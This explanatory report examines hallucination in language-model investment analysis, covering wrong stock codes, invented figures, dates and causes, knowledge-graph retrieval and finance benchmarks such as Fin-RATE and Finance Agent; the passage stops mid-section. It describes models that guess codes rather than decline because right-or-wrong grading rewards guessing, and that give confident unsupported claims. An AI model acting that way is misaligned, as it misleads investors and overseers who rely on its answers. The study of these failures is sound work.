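# Hallucination in LLM investment analysis, and whether knowledge-graph retrieval reduces it

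## What do hallucination, grounding and knowledge graph mean here?

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn patterns from enormous collections of text and then produce new text one piece at a time. Researchers and financial firms have applied them to company reports, news and earnings calls. *Bridging Language Models and Financial Analysis* (Lopez-Lira, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) surveys uses ranging from predicting share prices to modelling bankruptcy risk.

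Language models write just as fluently when they lack the facts. A model may give one company's stock code to another, or state a profit figure that nobody reported. This is usually called hallucination. One proposed remedy is to store facts about companies in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, and have the model answer from facts that a program retrieves from it. Whether this works depends partly on what researchers count, and they count rather different things under the same terms.

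### False claims and unsupported claims

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", so a correct guess does not count. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, counts any statement unsupported by the model's training data as a hallucination, even if it happens to be correct. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, distinguishes factuality hallucination, which conflicts with what is known about the world, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the material the user supplied.

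In this report, a hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that the evidence it was given does not support. This broad definition is safer for investment questions because a reader who cannot trace a figure cannot tell whether the model knew it or was right by luck. A claim is grounded if it follows from a source the system can point to, even if that source is wrong.

An invented company, Dunmarrow Pumps, which makes pumps for desalination plants, illustrates the difference. A model's only evidence about it is a newspaper item reporting that first-half profit rose 21% and that the company bought a smaller firm, Quill Valves, in March. The purchase did happen, but the 21% is a misprint, and the company's accounts show 12%.

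If the model writes that Dunmarrow makes desalination pumps, the claim is true but ungrounded, because the newspaper item contains nothing about products. If the model writes that profit rose 21%, the claim is grounded but false. Both count as hallucinations under the broad definition, but they need different fixes. Checking the answer against the newspaper item would flag the harmless claim about pumps and miss the harmful one about profit.

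Answers supported by the retrieved evidence are often still wrong. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports a test on 16,800 answers to questions about retail data, in which a judge without access to the correct answers checked whether the retrieved evidence supported every claim. Of all the answers, 0.9% were correct but unsupported, while 24.7% were supported but incorrect. More than a third of the answers that passed the support check were therefore wrong. This kind of error can occur because the source contains a misprint, or because the system retrieves last year's record and copies it accurately. The test used retail data, so the proportions may not carry over to finance.

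The two faults also differ in how hard they are to detect. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that checking whether a claim is true requires an outside authority, while checking whether it is supported requires only the evidence the model was meant to use. For a listed company, the outside authority is usually a filing or an exchange record, which someone has to look up. A footnote is not enough to show that a claim is supported, because an answer can be correct while [its citations do not support its claims]. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) treats this problem as separate from factual error.

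### Tickers, exchange suffixes and ISINs

An entity identifier is a code that picks out one company or security. The most familiar is the ticker, the short symbol under which a share trades on a particular exchange. A company can have several tickers. The bank HSBC, for example, is HSBA in London, 5 in Hong Kong and HSBC in New York. The same symbol can also stand for different companies on different exchanges, so data services often add an exchange suffix, as in VOD.L, where the L marks Vodafone's London listing. Without the suffix, the code may match no company or the wrong one.

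Even within one country, tickers can be ambiguous. FINRA's *Stock Up on Information Before Buying Stock*, a guide from the body that oversees US brokers, says that well over 20,000 companies have shares that trade in the United States and that exchanges can change or reassign symbols. It gives the example of investors who wanted shares in the video-calling company Zoom in early 2020. Zoom Video Communications traded as ZM, Zoom Technologies as ZOOM, and Zoom Telephonics as ZMTP. Symbols are also reused. V has meant Visa since 2008 but meant Vivendi before that, and a model can still learn the earlier meaning from old articles.

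The ISIN (International Securities Identification Number) is more stable. It has twelve characters: a two-letter prefix, nine letters or digits, and a check digit calculated from the others. ANNA's *ISIN Uniform Guidelines* (2025), the rules of the association that oversees the numbering, assign the code to the security and, for shares, do not tie it to a market. Mercedes-Benz shares therefore have the ISIN DE0007100000 on every exchange where they trade. A paperless share normally keeps its ISIN when the company changes its name, but a reverse split (several old shares merged into one) requires a new code. Agencies should never reuse an old one.

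The check digit catches many typing errors, but it cannot show that a code belongs to the company in question. A code for the wrong company is the error that matters most for an investor, because software uses the identifier to look up prices, fetch filings and place orders. If the identifier is wrong, all the information that follows can be accurate and well sourced but about another firm.

### Fetching the facts first

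Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching relevant material first and having the model answer from it. It takes three steps.

1. **Index.** Before anyone asks anything, a program sorts the material into a form it can search.
2. **Retrieve.** When a question arrives, the program picks out the items that seem to bear on it.
3. **Answer.** The program hands those items to the model along with the question, usually with an instruction to rely on them.

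Text retrieval splits documents into passages and turns each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding or vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the question and fetches the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends testing retrieval and answering separately, because either can fail while the other works. The search may return the wrong passages, or the model may get the right ones and write something that doesn't match them.

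A search by similarity of meaning can easily return facts about the wrong company. Suppose there is also an unrelated company called Dunmarrow Energy. A report on its half-year profit would be worded much like one on Dunmarrow Pumps, so a search for one company's profit could return the other's.

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities (nodes) joined by typed relations (edges). Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, often with a date. A small graph about Dunmarrow Pumps might hold six triples.

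| Subject | Relation | Object | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunmarrow Pumps | stock code | DNMP.L | |
| Dunmarrow Pumps | industry | industrial machinery | |
| Dunmarrow Pumps | product | desalination pumps | |
| Dunmarrow Pumps | bought | Quill Valves | 3 March 2026 |
| Dunmarrow Pumps | reported | first-half profit up 12% | 30 July 2026 |
| first-half profit up 12% | main cause | new Gulf contract | 30 July 2026 |

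The top three rows form an attribute graph, which holds fairly stable facts. The dated rows form an event graph, which holds events and, in the last row, a reason for one of them. *FinKario* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides its graph the same way. A language model extracts that graph from brokers' research reports, and each fact has four parts: head, relation, tail and time.

A knowledge graph needs consistent names. If one report has "Dunmarrow Pumps plc" and another "Dunmarrow", a program that doesn't match them creates two nodes and splits the company's facts between them. Entity normalisation maps the different names to one node. Li and colleagues give the example of merging "BYD Inc." and "BYD Auto" into "BYD". Matching that is too loose would also merge Dunmarrow Pumps with Dunmarrow Energy, a different company.

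Graph retrieval fetches nodes, triples or connected parts of the graph instead of passages. To explain why Dunmarrow's profit rose, the program finds the company's node, follows the "reported" edge to the profit figure, and then follows "main cause" to the Gulf contract. No single document has to contain the whole chain. The method is especially attractive for identifiers such as the stock code, which is one edge away from the company, so the model can copy it instead of recalling it. The stored facts can still be false. If the graph's builders had worked from the newspaper item, the fifth row would hold 21%, and the model would repeat the misprint in an answer fully grounded in the graph.

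### Four measures

Experiments in this field report four quantities, and a system can do well on one and badly on the next.

Identifier accuracy is the share of requested codes that the model gives exactly right, including the exchange. A blank counts as a miss, but it is much less dangerous than a wrong code, so the rate of wrong codes should be measured separately.

The share of claims supported by evidence, which some papers call faithfulness, comes from splitting an answer into single claims and checking each against the retrieved material:

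$$\text{share supported} = \frac{\text{claims the evidence supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

Commey gives the example of an answer about the side effects of aspirin. Three of its four claims appear in the retrieved text. The fourth, that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients, is correct but does not appear there, so the answer scores 75%. The score depends on how strict the checker is. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a strict rule that requires the evidence to directly justify a claim's full meaning and counts partial or indirect support as none.

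Answer accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Papers differ on how to score a refusal. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a refusal as accurate when the model should have refused the question. In one of its tests, the model should have refused every question, so accuracy was the refusal rate.

The fourth measure is how often a model declines to answer, and the other measures can mislead without it. OpenAI reports that two of its models had similar accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions: the older o4-mini got 24% right and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. But o4-mini declined only 1% of the questions and answered 75% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and answered 26% wrongly.

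Even "hallucination rate" has more than one formula. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, divides them by all responses that were not correct, to measure how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. Applied to the SimpleQA numbers, that formula turns 26% and 75% into about 33% and 99%. A model can also get a low rate under this formula by declining often, even if it knows little. In an earlier snapshot of the firm's rankings, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 67% of answers right, but the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

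One short answer can pull all four measures apart. Suppose a user asks for Dunmarrow Pumps's stock code, the change in its first-half profit and the size of its order book, and the model has the six triples above. It replies:

> Dunmarrow Pumps (DNME.L) makes desalination pumps. First-half profit rose 12% because of the purchase of Quill Valves. The data do not include the size of the order book.

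The code belongs to Dunmarrow Energy, so identifier accuracy is zero out of one. The answer makes four claims about the company: its code, its product, the rise in profit and the reason for the rise. The graph supports the product and the rise, which gives 50%. It contains both the purchase and the profit but links the profit to the Gulf contract, so the stated reason fails. The user asked three things, and the answer got one right and properly declined one. Answer accuracy is therefore 33%, or 67% under the rule that rewards a proper refusal. The rate of declining is one in three.

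The invented reason does not affect the accuracy score because the user did not ask for a reason. Investment answers are full of unrequested explanations like this, and a test that grades only the requested facts will miss them.

### The question

The question is whether graph retrieval lowers the rates of wrong identifiers and unsupported claims, and compared with what. Almost any relevant evidence might help a model that has no retrieval, so outperforming such a model is weak support for graphs in particular. A comparison with text retrieval tests whether storing facts as triples adds anything to fetching passages. For identifiers, the strongest alternative may be a plain data lookup, in which a program reads the code from an exchange's list or a financial database without using a graph. A fair test uses the same model and questions throughout and reports how often each system declined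 to answer, since a system can avoid all errors by never answering.

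## Why do language models give companies the wrong identifiers?

Haier Biomedical makes refrigerators and freezers for laboratories and trades in Shanghai under the code 688139.SH. In an appendix to the FinKario paper, Li and colleagues asked five AI systems whether the stock was worth buying compared with others in its industry, and where its price would go. Stock-Chain, a finance system built on a language model, gave the code as 600193.SS and described a leading biopharmaceutical company that makes blood products, vaccines and medical devices. The system that answered from the FinKario graph gave the right code. The other three (FinGPT, XuanYuan-6B and GPT-4o-mini) gave only general advice about uncertainty and risk, with no code or analysis.

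The code 600193 is real and belongs to a building contractor with 77 employees that works on theme park venues and high-end hotels, according to Morningstar's company profile, *Shanghai Prosolar Resources Development Co Ltd*. The company also has a sideline in automated text messages and voice calls, according to *Shanghai Prosolar Resources Development*, its profile on the trading app moomoo. Neither profile mentions Haier or medicine.

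The description better fits a sister company, Shanghai RAAS Blood Products. Haier Group, the appliance maker that controls Haier Biomedical, agreed in December 2023 to buy a fifth of RAAS. With voting rights that the seller handed over, this gave it 26.58% of the votes, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese White Goods Giant Haier Gets Greenlight to Take Control*. Moomoo reported that the change of control took effect in July 2024. *China's Haier Biomedical, RAAS Sink After Terminating Merger Plan* (Ge, 2025) reports that the two companies then planned to merge, but dropped the plan in January 2025. News stories therefore named them together from the end of 2023, and a system that had learned from or retrieved such stories could easily have attributed RAAS's business to Haier Biomedical. This does not explain the vaccines, since these reports describe RAAS only as a maker of blood and plasma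 products.

But RAAS's code is 002252.SZ, so confusing the two companies doesn't explain 600193. The answer seems to make two separate errors about Haier Biomedical, giving it a building contractor's code and a blood-products firm's business. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes a similar fault in models that look up live data, whose answers sometimes mix figures from different firms. The wrong code also looks a little like the right one, since both start with 6 and end with the digits 1, 3 and 9 in some order. This could mean the model only partly learned the code, but it may be chance.

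One case, chosen by the makers of a rival system, doesn't show how often the error occurs. The mistake also may not have come from the model's memory. In the paper's main experiments, Li and colleagues gave the competing models passages retrieved from brokers' reports, but they don't specify whether Stock-Chain received any for this question.

### A string that has to be memorised

A language model writes a stock code as it writes any other text, one piece at a time, choosing each piece by how probable it is given the text so far. After "Haier Biomedical" and an opening bracket, a code is very likely to come next, because many financial articles put one there. The format of six digits, a dot and two letters is easy to learn, but the correct digits are harder. If the training text often paired this company with 688139, those digits will be by far the most probable. If it rarely did, the probability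 spreads over many equally plausible codes, and the model still writes one of them.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts from facts that can be worked out from rules. A model can work out the product of two numbers it has never seen together, but it can't work out a company's stock code, because the exchange could have assigned a different one.

Real codes follow some patterns. In mainland China, the first digits show where a share trades: 688 is Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies, 600 is Shanghai's main board, and 002 is Shenzhen. American tickers often abbreviate the company's name, as MSFT does for Microsoft. These patterns help a model guess, but they also make its wrong guesses look plausible.

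OpenAI's paper on hallucination uses birthdays as its example of an arbitrary fact. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of their team, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts from a simpler task, labelling statements as valid or false. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The researchers prove that the rate at which the model generates false statements is at least about twice its rate of mislabelling, minus some correction terms. If nothing in the training data separates the true birthday from the 364 false ones, the model will mislabel many of them and so will also generate false ones.

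For arbitrary facts they obtain a floor that depends on how many facts the training data contain only once:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's answers that are false. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question c. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. A six-digit code has almost a million possible wrong answers, so the second term is close to zero. With a hundred million training examples, the third term is about 0.015. The result is therefore close to the singleton rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training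 data, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

A model could memorise the facts it sees once in training, but counting them gives an estimate of how many facts are missing from the training data, and the model can only guess at those. This idea comes from Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a sample appear only once, then about a fifth of the next draws will be items that the sample did not contain.

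By this argument, models should make few errors on Apple, whose ticker appears next to its name in a vast number of documents, and many on a small firm whose code appears in a few filings. The size of the effect for tickers is unknown because no one seems to have counted how many company codes appear only once in a training set. The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, which is only partly true of tickers.

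### Why the model doesn't leave the code blank

The floor applies to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. In later training, developers could teach it to decline when it is unsure, but OpenAI's researchers argue that common tests discourage this. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at most.

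If a model's best guess at a ticker has a 30% chance of being right, the guess earns 0.3 points on average under right-or-wrong grading. A blank earns nothing, so guessing is always the better choice. The researchers propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong code loses nine points, so the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average, and the model scores higher by leaving the code out. A heavy penalty suits identifiers because a wrong code does much more harm than a blank.

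Three of the five systems in the Haier case declined to forecast a share price, but that is different from leaving out a code they haven't learned. The case doesn't show what they would have written if Li and colleagues had asked only for the code.

### Codes that look alike, change, or come in several forms

A model can make mistakes even with a code it has seen many times, commonly by confusing it with a similar one. Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, gives the hypothetical example of a client who asks to buy APLE, the ticker of the hotel owner Apple Hospitality REIT, and an AI agent that takes this as an order for Apple Inc., whose ticker is AAPL. The memorisation account makes this error quite plausible, because AAPL is far more common in text and APLE looks very much like a misspelling of it.

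In old text, a ticker symbol that has since been reassigned, such as Visa's V, refers to the company that used it before, and a delisted company's symbol still refers to that company. Kang and Liu (2023) found in *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* that GPT-4 still matched PERF to Perfumania Holdings, which had left the stock market.

Some companies, like HSBC, have a different ticker on each exchange, and some shares have two codes for a single listing. The chip designer Montage Technology is 688008 in Shanghai, but the clearing system of HKEX, which runs Hong Kong's exchange, uses 30008 for the same share. A question about a company's code can therefore have more than one right answer.

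Company names also vary, especially in translation. Two apparently machine-translated Yicai Global news items, *Haier Group's strategic stake in Shanghai Les* (2023) and *Haier Group's Big Health Territory Expansion Cost 12.5 billion Yuan*, refer to Grifols, the Spanish firm that sold Haier its stake in RAAS, as "Killiford" and "Kilifu", and to RAAS as "Shanghai Laishi", "Shanghai Les" and "Shanghai Rex". They also write RAAS's stock code as both SZ002252 and 002252.SZ, while Ge's report uses SHE: 002252. A model trained on such text has to connect several names with several spellings of one code.

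The suffix causes a milder problem. Chinese data services usually mark a Shanghai listing with .SH, while Yahoo Finance uses .SS. So 688139.SS and 688139.SH are the same share, but a test that compares the strings exactly would wrongly treat them as different. Stock-Chain's answer had the wrong digits, but its suffix was fine. Other suffixes do change the meaning: 000001.SZ is Ping An Bank in Shenzhen, while 000001.SH is the Shanghai Composite, which is an index rather than a share. A fair test has to treat .SS and .SH as equal and .SZ as different.

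### How often models get codes wrong

Kang and Liu ran an early test, on models now long out of date, that asked for the company behind each of 1,215 symbols from three American exchanges. This is the reverse of the Haier question, and models often learn a fact in one direction without being able to use it in the other. GPT-4 declined to answer for 42.3% of the symbols and was right on 90.4% of the rest, so it named the right company for about 52% of all the symbols and a wrong one for about 6%. The small open models did far worse. The four versions of Llama 2 scored between 12% and 24%, and FinMA, which had extra training on finance, scored 7%, about half the score of the model it was built from. The Llama 2 scores rose to between 62% and 69% when the models were given passages from Wikipedia.

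In a newer test, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025, *FinAI Data Assistant*) gave company names to gpt-4o, gpt-4.1 and gpt-5 and asked for the tickers, without retrieval. Going from name to ticker is the direction that matters for the Haier case. The models made almost no mistakes on Nasdaq-100 companies. Accuracy was also high for the S&P 500 and rose with newer models, though it was slightly lower for the index's current members than for its members before each model's training data ended.

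This is good evidence that recent models rarely get the tickers of big American companies wrong. But the memorisation account predicts that too, because those tickers appear most often in text. It also predicts more errors for small, foreign or delisted companies, and there seems to be no published test of current models on those.

*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence from a test of how well models recall the yearly revenue of 17,621 companies listed in the United States. Among the four models that responded to all of the roughly 197,000 questions, the odds of a right answer were about 2.5 to 3.6 times higher when a company's market value was ten times larger. The odds of a wrong figure were also 1.1 to 1.8 times higher, because the models more often gave no figure for small companies. If models recall company codes the way they recall revenues,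 they may be most likely to give wrong codes for moderately well-known companies, which are familiar enough to prompt an answer but not well enough known for the model to get it right. Haier Biomedical, a lesser-known company with a famous name, could be one of these. This is only a guess, because revenue is a different kind of fact.

For recent models and obscure codes, the best evidence comes from medicine. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label phrases in hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms. They tested three ways of asking without retrieval, and one in which a program first fetched the five closest catalogue entries for the model to choose from. The table shows how often the models produced codes that were not in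 the catalogue's current US edition, and how often they produced codes that broke its formatting rules and so could never have existed.

| Model | Share of all codes that were not in the catalogue, without retrieval | Share of distinct codes with an impossible format, without retrieval | Share of distinct codes with an impossible format, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12–14% | 19–37% | 0% |
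| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11–14% | 25–42% | 0.02% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18–19% | 34–54% | 0.02% |

The study's most striking figures, in the middle column, count each distinct code once, however often the model used it. When every use is counted, about one in every five to nine codes did not exist. Another 3% to 5% of the distinct codes were real but withdrawn, much like PERF. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from another medical vocabulary, much like giving a Hong Kong code for a Shanghai share.

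Retrieval nearly stopped the models from inventing codes, but most of the codes they then chose were wrong. With Opus 4.6, for example, 68% of the labels were right in the best setting without retrieval, compared with 20% with it. Born and colleagues did not tune the search, so a better one might have improved the results. They also work at, or with, a firm that sells a competing system, and they used that system to relabel the test data, so the accuracy figures are less trustworthy than the counts of non-existent codes.

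Born and colleagues found that rare medical concepts led to invented codes only slightly more often than common ones did (a correlation of about −0.04 between frequency and invention), which seems to conflict with the memorisation account. Invented codes were most common for everyday blood-test abbreviations, such as MCH and RDW. But the study measured how often a concept comes up in hospital notes, and doctors can write "RDW" often without ever writing its code next to it. Memorisation should depend on how often the name and the code appear together in the training data, which the study did not measure. Models may likewise get a company's ticker wrong if the company is often in the news but seldom appears there with its ticker.

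These rates probably overstate the problem for shares, because tickers are shorter than SNOMED codes and far more common in ordinary text. But the impossible medical codes are easier to catch, because almost all of them had a wrong check digit, which a simple program can detect. A stock code has no check digit, and many of the codes a model might make up already belong to another company, as 600193 did.

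## Which unsupported claims do models make about investments, and how often?

A program can check a stock code against an exchange's list, but the figures, dates, comparisons and reasons in an investment answer are harder to check. Two studies from 2026 sort the mistakes that models make in such answers. In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and sorted the errors into 13 types. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, by two researchers at Spain's securities regulator, lists 22 types. They compiled the list while ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity scored the 35 stocks of Spain's main share index every month from April 2025 to January 2026.

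### Numbers, periods, attributes, trends and causes

Some figures have no source. In the Spanish study, one answer used a closing share price of 18.40 that appeared nowhere in the available data. Another gave a price-earnings ratio (the share price divided by yearly profit per share) of 22, which the model inferred from a text that only described the company as overvalued. Other figures are real but come from the wrong place, such as a price-earnings ratio of 18.34 that a model took from the wrong row of a web table. A program that searches the source for each number would catch the invented price but not the misread ratio.

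A model can also attach a correct figure to the wrong date. One answer in the Spanish study combined 2025 earnings per share with a 2024 share price, which gives a valuation that belongs to neither year. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model tracking a company's revenue by region recalled two correct percentages but swapped their years. It reported a rise from 65% in 2022 to 70% in 2023, when the figure had fallen from 70% to 65%.

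Founder Securities, a Chinese broker, made a similar error in a report on the property market published in June 2026. It wrote that a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, on 7 June 2026 had called for new measures to reduce unsold housing and steady the market. According to *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026), in the newspaper 经济参考报 (Economic Information Daily), the wording matches the official account of a meeting on 7 June 2024. The State Council held no such meeting on 7 June 2026, and the nearest one, on 5 June, did not deal with property.

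Nobody has established how this happened. People in the industry suspect AI, because accurate content with a wrong date looks like a typical language-model error. The article also says an AI tool may have collected web text in which someone had already changed the date. In that case the claim would be grounded but false, like the misprint about Dunmarrow's profit. An analyst who reused an old paragraph and updated the year would have produced the same sentence without AI.

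Invented attributes are false or unsupported statements about what a company is or does, such as Stock-Chain's claim that Haier Biomedical makes vaccines. They often come from confusing one company with another. In the Spanish study, a model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German staffing firm, to assess Amadeus IT Group, a Spanish travel-technology company.

Invented comparisons and trends do more damage than a single wrong figure because they directly determine the conclusion. Jiang and colleagues describe a model that had to compare a company's current ratio in two different years. This ratio is the assets a company can soon turn into cash divided by the debts due within a year, and the balance sheet listed both. The model made up the ratios instead of calculating them, and its figures moved in the opposite direction to the real ones.

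An unsupported cause is an explanation that the evidence does not contain. In another of their examples, a model compared the 2020 liquidity (cash available to pay bills) of two companies, Cadiz and Houston. It credited Cadiz with Houston's improvement and the financing that explained it, and mixed in data from 2021. Cadiz's cash position had worsened. Because the explanation was true of Houston, the answer would have sounded reasonable to anyone who had not read the filings.

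Neither list has a category for unsupported causes, so there is no count of how often models invent them. The nearest category in *Fin-RATE*, "excessive inference", covers any speculative conclusion the facts don't justify. Causes are also harder to check than figures. A filing usually contains management's own explanation of the results, and a model that repeats it makes a grounded claim, even if management picked the most flattering explanation.

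### How often the models in Fin-RATE were wrong

Jiang and colleagues collected 2,472 filings by 43 companies from 2020 to 2025 and split them into 15,311 passages. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 drafted questions and answers from this material. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B then removed any that looked wrong, and people checked the rest. The resulting 7,500 questions are divided equally among questions about a single passage, comparisons between companies in the same sector and year, and questions about how one company changed over several years.

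In the main test, each model received the passages that contained the answer, so a poor search could not explain its errors. Three models graded each answer as correct, partial (sound but incomplete), incorrect (containing factual errors or contradictions) or failed (empty or off topic). The table gives the shares of correct and incorrect answers for four of the 17 models and for human experts who answered the same questions. Most answers that were neither correct nor incorrect were partial, except in the comparisons by Fin-R1 and Qwen3-235B, many of which failed.

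| | Single passage | Comparing companies | One company over several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 43% right, 15% wrong | 44% right, 29% wrong | 44% right, 24% wrong |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% right, 15% wrong | 29% right, 32% wrong | 32% right, 23% wrong |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% right, 18% wrong | 14% right, 32% wrong | 20% right, 31% wrong |
| Fin-R1, a small model trained on finance | 57% right, 18% wrong | 3% right, 60% wrong | 10% right, 62% wrong |
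| Human experts | 92% right, 1% wrong | 83% right, 3% wrong | 86% right, 2% wrong |

The share of answers with factual errors is a better guide to hallucination than the share that were not fully correct. GPT-5 failed to give a fully correct answer to 57% of the single-passage questions, but most of those answers only left something out. It made factual errors in about one in seven answers when given the right passage and in more than one in four when it had to compare companies, while the experts almost never made factual errors.

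Averaged over all 17 models, accuracy fell from 29% on single passages to 10% on comparisons and 14% on questions about several years. The paper's abstract matches these two declines to the wrong tasks. Fin-R1 was the most accurate model on single passages, but its accuracy fell sharply on the other two tasks. Jiang and colleagues think that financial training on one document at a time teaches a model to fill gaps with familiar patterns, such as a number or relation typical of similar companies. Models guess stock codes in a similar way.

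The three graders' combined verdicts agreed with human ratings about 89% to 90% of the time, which leaves considerable room for error in measuring a rate of 15%. The graders were GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, so some models graded their own answers.

The counts of particular errors are even looser, because an error counts if any one of the three graders reports it. For comparisons between companies, the graders reported 22,885 invented company attributes. The 17 models gave about 38,200 comparison answers that were not fully correct, and about 60% of these contained an invented attribute if no answer was counted twice. The comparison questions also had 4,834 more invented comparisons than the single-passage questions, and 3,964 more cases in which a model mistook one company, person or other named thing for another.

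For questions about several years, 8.4% of the errors were invented trends and 5.0% were wrong periods, while 35.4% came from misunderstanding the question. When asked how something had changed, models often summarised each year in turn, which can be useless to an investor even if every claim is true.

Retrieval made the results much worse in a smaller test on 500 questions of each kind, where the models had to answer from the five passages that a search returned. With the best of five search methods for each task, GPT-5 was right on 26% of single-passage questions, 11% of comparisons and 19% of questions about several years. Between 40% and 49% of its answers contained factual errors. Almost none were empty or off topic, so the model apparently answered even when the passages were poor.

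For 58% of the questions about several companies, the search found no passages on at least one of the companies. Searching by exact words found evidence from the right year for 94% of the questions about several years, compared with 75% for searching by similarity of meaning. Passages about the same topic in different years have similar meanings, but an exact-word search can match the year.

### Where newer models stand

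The models in *Fin-RATE* are now well behind the best, and other tests have produced more favourable results. FinanceBench is a 2023 set of questions about American company filings. Fortune (2023) reported on tests by Patronus AI, whose staff helped write the benchmark. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic often answered questions about SEC filings wrongly, and they did poorly even when a retrieval system searched the documents for them.

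Scores on FinanceBench have since risen substantially. Wizwand's *Long-document Question Answering on FinanceBench (FB)*, a page that collects published results, lists GPT-4.1 alone at 82% in April 2026. A later listing, Wizwand's *Question Answering on FinanceBench N=150*, shows the small model GPT-5-mini scoring 92% with a system that lets it direct its own searches and 94% when given the right evidence. The top score is 98.7%, from Mafin 2.5, a commercial system from Vectify AI. These results come from different papers and set-ups, so small gaps between them mean little.

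There seem to be no published FinanceBench scores for the strongest models of late 2026. One likely reason is that the test has become too easy to tell them apart. Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) write in *FrontierFinance* that current models have largely saturated tests of extracting data from financial documents.

The lowest hallucination rate comes from Financial Touchstone, a set of 2,967 questions on 495 annual reports from around the world, with the relevant text supplied for each question. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Sporer, 2026) tested 20 models on it. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, at 88.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate, at 0.08%, or about two answers. The rate in *Fin-RATE* was 15% or more. The models differ, but much of the gap probably arises because Financial Touchstone asks for facts in a supplied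 text, while *Fin-RATE* asks for comparisons and trends.

In harder tests, the model has to find the documents itself. The best known may be Finance Agent, run by the testing company Vals AI. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of AI models, describes the test's second version as 927 questions of the kind an entry-level analyst would handle. One is whether the health insurer Centene owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and which year came closer to triggering one. The model has to take figures from two annual reports and apply the rule that sets how much of its premiums an insurer must spend on care. Three models grade each answer and award partial credit unless it has a disqualifying fault.

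Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, updated on 19 November 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first with 69.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 60.8%. The top twenty models are within seven points of one another. Among them, Inkling 2 Small scored 67.5% and cost $0.18 a question, compared with $4.83 for Claude Fable 5.2.

A model loses points for leaving out a required item as well as for inventing one, so the missing 30% is not a hallucination rate. Unsupported claims can also go unpenalized. *FinFIRST* (2026) explains that the grader in the benchmark's first version assesses what the answer contains, not the search or reasoning behind it, so a lucky guess can pass.

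Zhang and colleagues used a harder test, with 220 questions from professional investors and 11,543 grading criteria, about 52 per question. By their scoring, Claude Fable 5 met 49.2% of the criteria, and the in-house system of their employer, Samaya AI, scored highest, at 56.0%. With so many criteria, a low score mostly reflects how much a good answer has to include.

The newest models handle financial documents better than those of 2023, but none of these tests measures how often their investment answers contain an unsupported comparison, trend or cause. Reports from the workplace don't provide that rate either. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) describes a survey by the software vendor Macabacus in which 62% of respondents believed that an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Nearly half of those respondents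 thought it had probably happened without anyone noticing.

### When the recommendation changes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models' final judgments instead of their individual claims. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, they tested whether a model reaches the same view of a company from a summary as from the full text. They used 300 quarterly report sections in which managers discuss the results, and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from S&P 100 companies during the first three quarters of fiscal 2025.

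Two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, read each text and estimated the chances that the share price would fall by more than 5%, rise by more than 5%, or move less than that over the next quarter. The researchers averaged three readings and used the most likely outcome to classify the call as bearish, bullish or neutral. Another model then cut the text to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length, and the two small models made the call again from those.

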